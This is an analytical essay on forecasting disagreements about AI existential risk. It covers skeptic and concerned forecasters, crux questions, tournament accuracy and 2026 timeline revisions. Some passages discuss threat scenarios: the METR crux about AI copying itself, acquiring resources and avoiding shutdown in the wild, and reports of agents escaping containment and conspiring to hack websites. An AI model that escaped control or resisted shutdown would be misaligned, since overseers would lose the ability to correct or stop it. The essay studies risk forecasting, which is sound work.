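Uncertainty is zero for someone who is sure either way and highest at 50%. At 25%, it is 0.244. The answer has a 20% chance of lowering the forecast to 6.2%, where uncertainty is 0.101, and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%, where uncertainty is 0.264. The average uncertainty after the answer is therefore 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.231. The value of information is the drop from 0.244 to 0.231, which is 0.013. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.244, so this question is about 5% as informative.

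That was typical of a concerned participant's best question. The median value of each person's best question was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. These figures are probably too high, because picking each person's best result from more than 30 quick forecasts also picks out careless answers that happened to look large. No single question did as well for a whole group. The best had a median value of 2.4% of the maximum for the concerned group and 1.15% for the skeptics.

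### The best crux

*Value of discrimination* measures how much closer the answer to a question can be expected to bring two people. The question that scored best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

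Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair in the middle of the results, a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

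Combining their two estimates (by taking the geometric mean of the odds) gives a 22% chance that METR will find the abilities. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than now. The published reduction of 5.35% comes from a measure that reflects the gap in both log-odds and probabilities. In log-odds alone, the expected reduction is less than 2%.

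Even this small gain occurs only because Blake considers the METR finding less likely than Yael does, and Yael would worry less if 2030 passed without it. Each person's two possible forecasts, weighted by how likely they consider each outcome, have to average out to their current one, so if both gave the finding the same chance, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points.

The two groups would therefore probably not converge on a middle estimate. Most likely, METR would not find these abilities, and the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to about 23%. If METR did find them, the skeptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's would stay at 25%. This less likely result would narrow the gap much more, by about 40% in log-odds. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance, and the skeptics gave it 1%.

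The concerned group's median would stay at 25% because its members read the finding in opposite ways. One would raise their forecast by ten percentage points because dangerous AI would have come sooner. Another would worry less because testers good enough to detect the behavior might catch it in time. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power disagreed in the same way about a breakdown that a plant had safely contained, but here the disagreement was among members of the concerned group.

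The two sides might also dispute whether METR had found what the question described. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong asked what an AI would have to do to avoid being shut down. Running spare copies of itself on several commercial cloud services might be enough, or it might have to break into secure private computing centers, which is far harder. One skeptic said that an AI could meet all three conditions by a narrow margin and still harm nobody.

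By the skeptics' own estimates, no crux could have closed most of the gap by 2030. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

### What each side wanted to know

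The questions that mattered to one group mostly didn't matter to the other. This table gives the median chance of some events by 2030, and the median forecast of existential catastrophe if they happen. The groups' initial forecasts of catastrophe were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
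| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI decides or heavily influences a democratic election on its own | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A theoretical solution to alignment would nearly end the concerned group's worry but would leave the median skeptic's forecast unchanged. Skeptics wanted to see what AI did in practice, and they would take an AI that killed people or interfered in an election much more seriously than any theory.

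Some popular topics made no difference to the median person in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw little connection between growth and AI risk, and some thought 4% wouldn't be very surprising. The economists and AI professionals who argue about growth are therefore probably having a different argument from people who disagree about extinction.

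Other questions may have failed because of their wording. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of it did not move either group's median. One participant in the concerned group thought such examples would be easy to produce.

The answers were also unstable. The organizers asked the METR question twice with almost the same wording, once for a forecast made in ten minutes and once for a forecast made in an hour. The concerned group's median probability that METR would find the abilities was 40% in the shorter version and 25% in the longer one. Differences between cruxes smaller than this deserve little weight, and Rosenberg and colleagues say only a few of their rankings hold up after allowing for chance.

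### Whose change of mind would count?

The most informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would, in 2030, put the probability of AI extinction at 5% or higher. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk.

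Rosenberg and colleagues suggest two explanations and think the second is more likely. The first is normative influence, in which people defer to their own group. The second is informational influence, in which people see someone whose judgment they trust change their mind and infer that this person has probably learned something surprising.

The size of the expected changes suggests that participants would treat their peers' views as information rather than just conform to them. If the median superforecaster reached 5% or more, the median skeptic would go only to 1%, still well below the group. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 6%, a larger cut than the researchers' own. People who only wanted to agree with their peers would have no reason to go further than them, but people who took the researchers' change as a sign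 of a major advance in safety might. These were ten-minute forecasts, though, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters themselves, so they were partly predicting their own future opinions.

School affiliation still matters when forecasters treat other people's opinions as evidence, because each side discounted what the other side's experts might learn. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said they would not change their forecasts at all if those researchers became less worried. One explained, "They seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group said they would give some weight to superforecasters changing their minds, but much less than to alignment researchers doing so.

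This is the distrust that keeps Aumann's theorem from applying. By the project's measure, the question about alignment researchers would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10% on average. The researchers would most likely stay worried, which would make the concerned participant in that pair more worried but would not change the skeptic's view.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides looked much closer when the organizers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Both expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic's answer was 2450 and three skeptics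 said it would never happen.

Some skeptics thought that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. They also gave about a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason. The concerned group put that chance at 4%.

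The organizers then asked about a set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. These are the median probabilities that at least one of them would happen:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

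(The skeptics' figures for the three periods don't add up to 30% because each is a separate median.)

Widening the range of harms narrowed the gap between the concerned group and the skeptics more than extending the deadline did. The final gap in log-odds was 5.3 for existential catastrophe by 2100, 1.9 for the wider set of harms by the same date, and 0.4 for those harms over a thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues emphasize the difference in timing, since the concerned group expected most of the danger this century and the skeptics spread it over the whole thousand years.

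Much of the skeptics' 30% may be for outcomes that most people would survive, so it doesn't mean that they think extinction is likely but far off. The two groups differed most over whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, which the skeptics gave a 0.02% chance and the concerned group a 12% chance. The skeptics' median was higher than the concerned group's for a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI, at 4% compared with 2%.

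Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, thought the project's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes he expected from AI. The definition excluded scenarios in which AI systems took permanent control while the economy boomed and many humans lived on. Josh Rosenberg replied that the organizers had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find a clear test for a permanent dystopia, and that their concerned advisers had thought the narrower one would cover enough of the risk.

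The organizers also asked about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median forecast was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The definition therefore explains some of the gap, but the medians still differ 32-fold on a question that doesn't depend on whether a few people survive.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also traced the disagreement to beliefs that go beyond AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the continents. These are base rates for different classes of event, and AI's record so far is not enough to tell which class AI belongs to.

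The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. David Mathers, another commenter, objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the group reasons that way about other subjects too. Otherwise it might be special pleading for a conclusion its members already favored. Ted Sanders suggested that the difference comes from the debate itself, because skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why, usually in several steps.

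Mathers accepted that explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He argued that if careful people with good forecasting records study such an argument for weeks and remain unconvinced, it is probably weaker than its supporters think. Lawsen replied that those records came from geopolitical questions that closed within months, and that several concerned participants had equally good or better records. Another reply in the Forecasting Research Institute's discussion was that the organizers had picked these skeptics because the argument hadn't convinced them.

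Mathers answered that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who weren't picked for their skepticism, hadn't changed their forecasts much either. That is a fair point, since the two projects partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Together they are good evidence that the case for high risk doesn't persuade most superforecasters, but much weaker evidence that the case is wrong, because the skeptics' arguments didn't persuade most of the concerned group.

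Personality might also explain why neither side moved. Skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group would be more open to unusual ideas. A stable trait like this could affect forecasts for 2100 without affecting forecasts for next year. This is still a guess, because nobody gave the participants a personality test.

### Why the project can't measure the between-school share

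The organizers used forecasts to assign people to the two groups, so a large share of the disagreement was bound to be between the groups. At the end of the project, the highest forecast among the skeptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%).

The design also left out people in the middle. The organizers looked for forecasts below 1% or above 10%, so the typical machine-learning researcher, who put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 5% in the 2023 survey, would have fit neither group. People near the middle might be easier to persuade, in which case the project's results understate how much debate can change people's minds.

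### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers do change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the forecasts of 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

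The average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 61%, gave the same answer twice. How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity with AI risk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
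| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people's estimates did not differ significantly with familiarity, so a lower starting point does not explain why newcomers moved further. A Bayesian would expect newcomers to move more, because someone who has already heard an argument has taken it into account and shouldn't move again when it is repeated. This also helps explain why the skeptics of 2023 hardly moved, since they had already been through a four-month tournament on the same subject.

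The result is weaker as evidence that the newcomers learned something true. Soares gave the talk and was one of the study's two authors, and the audience answered immediately afterward, when some may have felt pressure to agree. Nobody asked them again months later. The people who had known only a little also gained the most confidence in their estimates, though the session lasted about an hour and its only invited expert was on one side. A talk by a skeptic might have moved them just as far in the other direction. The small decline among experts is based on only two people.

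### A joint statement by rival forecasters

Some opponents have looked for agreement without an organizer. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. That November the two teams co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

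The *AI 2027* team began by saying it expected radical change within a decade, possibly including superintelligence, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor said they expected gradual economic growth like that from earlier technologies. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team calls its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of its limits are irrelevant. Both teams could live to check this prediction, unlike one about a catastrophe in 2100.

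The common ground was largely about policy. According to an AI-generated abstract of the article, Kapoor and his four co-authors agree that nobody has solved alignment and that training alone can't be relied on to make AI safe. They want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, require openness and independent audits from developers, and prevent AI from improving itself unsupervised. People with very different forecasts can support all of this. One of the 2023 skeptics likewise said that governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity exactly as they would to a 25% chance.

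## Has new evidence since 2022 moved the groups?

AI has advanced faster since 2022 than either superforecasters or experts predicted. The two groups now give similar forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It is much harder to tell whether their forecasts of catastrophe have moved closer, because researchers have rarely asked the same people about it twice.

### The first scores from the 2022 tournament

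By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, and the organizers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Three of the questions asked how well AI would do on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. These are the probabilities each group gave to what happened, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them:

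| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Each ratio works as a likelihood ratio for the claim that experts understood AI progress better. The same improvement in language models probably explains all four results, so together they count as one surprise. Someone who began with no preference between the groups should therefore be only about 70–80% confident that the experts understood progress better. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 and justify about 98% confidence.

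Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. People who specialize in a technology may expect more of it, but two fields are too few to show a general pattern.

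### Why short-run accuracy doesn't settle the argument

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited those rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

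The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate participants were about as worried about 2100 as the least accurate.

People trust superforecasters' low estimates of extinction in large part because of their forecasting record. If the more accurate forecasters had leaned toward low estimates, or toward high ones, an outsider would have had what Vavova calls an independent reason to trust that side. They leaned neither way, so neither side can cite its accuracy as a reason to be trusted. In 2022, the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, which seemed to favor the skeptics, but lower estimates have not since gone with greater accuracy about real events.

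The result also suggests that people's forecasts for 2100 differ because of something the short-run questions didn't test, such as their priors or their assumptions about how advanced AI would behave. The evidence is weak, though, partly because only a few of the questions were about AI. Also, when nearly everyone correctly says that a rare event won't happen, it is hard to tell from the scores who is skilled, and a noisy measure of skill will correlate poorly with anything.

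The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he has, that will be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, with a likelihood ratio of 9. If he hasn't, the ratio in the superforecasters' favor will be only about 1.1.

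### The same people, nine months later

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, repeated a question from the panel's first survey in summer 2025. It asked how much AI will matter by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these averages for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

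| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between them fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The noisy-data model of economic forecasts predicts this, because if both groups see the same news and give it the same weight, the group that starts further from what the news implies will move more. Each group moved as if it had weighted its old view and the news roughly equally.

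If the public had seen the same news as the other groups and given it the same weight, its average should have risen by about 0.56 points, eight times as much as it did. Most members of the public probably saw less of the news about AI or thought it less important.

Individual forecasts moved much more than the averages. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point, so roughly a quarter moved by more than the original gap between the groups. Some of this movement probably comes from people answering the same question inconsistently.

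Superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did in the 2022 tournament, but they now expect slightly faster progress on several capability questions. Their median date for artificial general intelligence is 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. They expect AI to succeed by 2028 at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, while experts say 2030 and the public 2037. The comparison is loose because LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, but a forecaster's group no longer indicates whether they will expect faster or slower progress in capability.

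Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts about AI's consequences. In the same survey, 69.8% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.

### Forecasts that events overtook

Many of LEAP's forecasts about AI itself are already out of date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of them with events. Benjamin Todd, a panel member, had forecast faster progress than most of the panel on the two tests in this table, and was still far too slow:

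| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

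In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the year-end forecast.

The largest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved one of the listed problems, on the equations of fluid flow. In November, AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes another proof from that month, in which Anthropic settled a problem that computer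 scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for their field's most famous question.

LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An early success is consistent with that forecast but contradicts the slow timetable behind it. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60% chance is about 6% a year, or 7% by September 2026. Todd's forecast was 7% by the end of 2027.

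Forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. So people who doubted that capable AI would quickly transform the economy have less reason to change their minds than people who doubted that AI would become as capable as it has.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. He suggests reading a company head's "six months" as six to 18 months. On this record, inside knowledge has improved the heads' forecasts more than their financial interest in high expectations has distorted them. But Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and he had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, so his ranking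 is less reliable than the tournament's formal scores.

His explanation for his own errors probably applies to others. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was sensible, but it makes every forecast too slow if the faster trend continues. Forecasters who rely on long-run base rates would give the old trend even more weight, which may be why superforecasters missed by more.

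### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

The cruxes in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were questions that resolve by 2030, and most of them ask whether something will happen by then. Those questions can resolve before the deadline only if the answer is "yes".

The best crux was the METR question about AI surviving on its own in the wild. Some events of 2026 come close to meeting parts of its conditions. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, lists AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites among the old prophecies that have now come true. But an agent that escapes from a test environment hasn't shown that it can support itself or survive attempts to stop it, and the question also requires an evaluator to conclude that it can. METR's best-known finding of late 2026, from a study inside Anthropic, concerned the speed of AI research rather than survival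 in the wild.

A theoretical solution to alignment would have reassured the concerned group more than any other result, but it seems no closer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports having seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027.

Each side also said it would change its forecast if its own peers changed theirs. The concerned group would have lowered its forecast sharply if leading alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. At least one prominent alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, has instead become more worried. He now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The matching question for skeptics depends on what the 2022 tournament's superforecasters believe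 in 2030.

The breakthroughs in mathematics were not among the leading cruxes, which is reasonable because both sides had already given about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all mental work by 2100. For them, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 is mainly evidence about when this will happen. It has little bearing on whether this would lead to extinction, which the skeptics doubted.

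### Changes of mind in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, regularly revises its forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the project hardly changed its dates and judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in the scenario.

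Three months later the team made a much larger change. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%. All of them now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

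They had written down their expectations beforehand and changed their views when events contradicted them, which Tetlock's political experts seldom did. But the new evidence is less solid than the size of the change suggests. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The 1.7 is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8, and the same calculation gives only about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range.

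Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, also changed his mind. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He cites METR's estimate and Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

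Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research, where a company needs training methods that work and can do without a new theory. His forecast depends on an assumption about how closely AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does well.

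Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same evidence and still expects a longer wait. In a conversation with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would soon improve itself fast enough to make about ten years of progress in six months, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree about whether better AI can keep speeding up research when computing power is fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be very confident that it can, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

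That is a modest disagreement for this subject. The gap between 20% and 50% is 1.4 in log-odds, and the gap between 10% and 50% is 2.2. By comparison, the concerned and skeptic groups' final forecasts of existential catastrophe in 2023 were 5.3 apart. Both men thought even Erdil's figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

Mowshowitz, a writer who closely follows AI news, agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He suspects that many people were updating late. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the acceleration for months, and he asks what else anyone expected METR to find. If people could predict what METR would report, they should have changed their forecasts before the report came out. Waiting was partly defensible, because a company has reasons to exaggerate its own progress. Its statements are therefore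 weak evidence, and confirmation from an outside group can reasonably change forecasts further.

These changes of mind are not independent. Lifland and colleagues call METR's study their biggest source of evidence, and Patel cites it too. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for helping with much of the research and writing of his essay. Several well-known people changed their minds in the same month, but much of that shift may come from one study and one intellectual community rather than from separate judgments.

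Aaronson, a computer scientist, focuses more on the people who haven't moved. He recalls that twenty years ago, skeptical academics would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematics problems. He now sees people accept each new achievement as if nobody had ever doubted it, then name another test that AI hasn't passed. This resembles the excuses Tetlock's experts made after failed forecasts. But Aaronson is reconstructing what people used to say, and he names no one who promised to change a forecast and then refused. Without such a record, it is hard to tell whether people have changed their standards or never thought the earlier tests were important.

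### Agreement on capability, disagreement on catastrophe

A forecaster can change their mind completely about the pace of AI progress but only slightly about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 30% if progress is rapid and 10% if it is slow, and thinks rapid progress is 50% likely, so her overall forecast is 20%. A skeptic puts the risk at 0.3% and 0.1% in the two cases and thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, so his overall forecast is 0.12%. The 20% and 0.12% are the two groups' final medians in 2023, but the other numbers are invented.

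New evidence then convinces both that rapid progress is 90% likely. Her forecast is now 28% and his is 0.28%. The gap has shrunk by about 8% in log-odds, from 5.3 to 4.9, but it has grown in percentage points. To close the rest, they would also have to agree about what rapid progress leads to.

The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo has the same problem. Patel identified a crux separate from their dispute over dates. They disagree about how well AI systems far more powerful than humans would treat people, and about whether the generally pleasant behavior of current systems is much evidence of that. Faster progress can't settle either question.

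The longest series of measurements comes from AI researchers, whose views of the timing have changed considerably without a visible change in their views of the danger. AI Impacts reports that the expected time until AI reaches human-level performance fell by one to five decades between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, depending on the question. It also reports that the median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction was the same in 2023 as in 2016.

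That comparison is imperfect because each round had different respondents and the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two. Many people choose 5% because it is a round number, which could hide a modest shift. The general question about extinction also had no deadline, so people who expected AI sooner had no reason to raise their answer unless they also thought an early arrival was more dangerous. LEAP's experts do seem to think so, since they gave much higher risks for rapid progress in their ninth survey.

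Asking the same people twice gives a better measurement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a small example from a Harvard audience, over a single evening in March 2026. Before the event, there was no gap between the risk estimates of newcomers and those of better-informed attendees. After hearing the same arguments, the better-informed gave lower estimates than the newcomers, with a correlation of −0.25 between familiarity and estimated risk.

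Researchers' opinions about policy may be changing, but they are a poor guide to how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could support that whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

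The best way to find out whether the gap has narrowed would be to ask participants in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration the original questions again, since their earlier forecasts are on record. Their new answers would show whether superforecasters who were wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad have also changed their minds about extinction. Repeating LEAP's ninth survey, with separate results for each group, would allow the same comparison for a larger panel.
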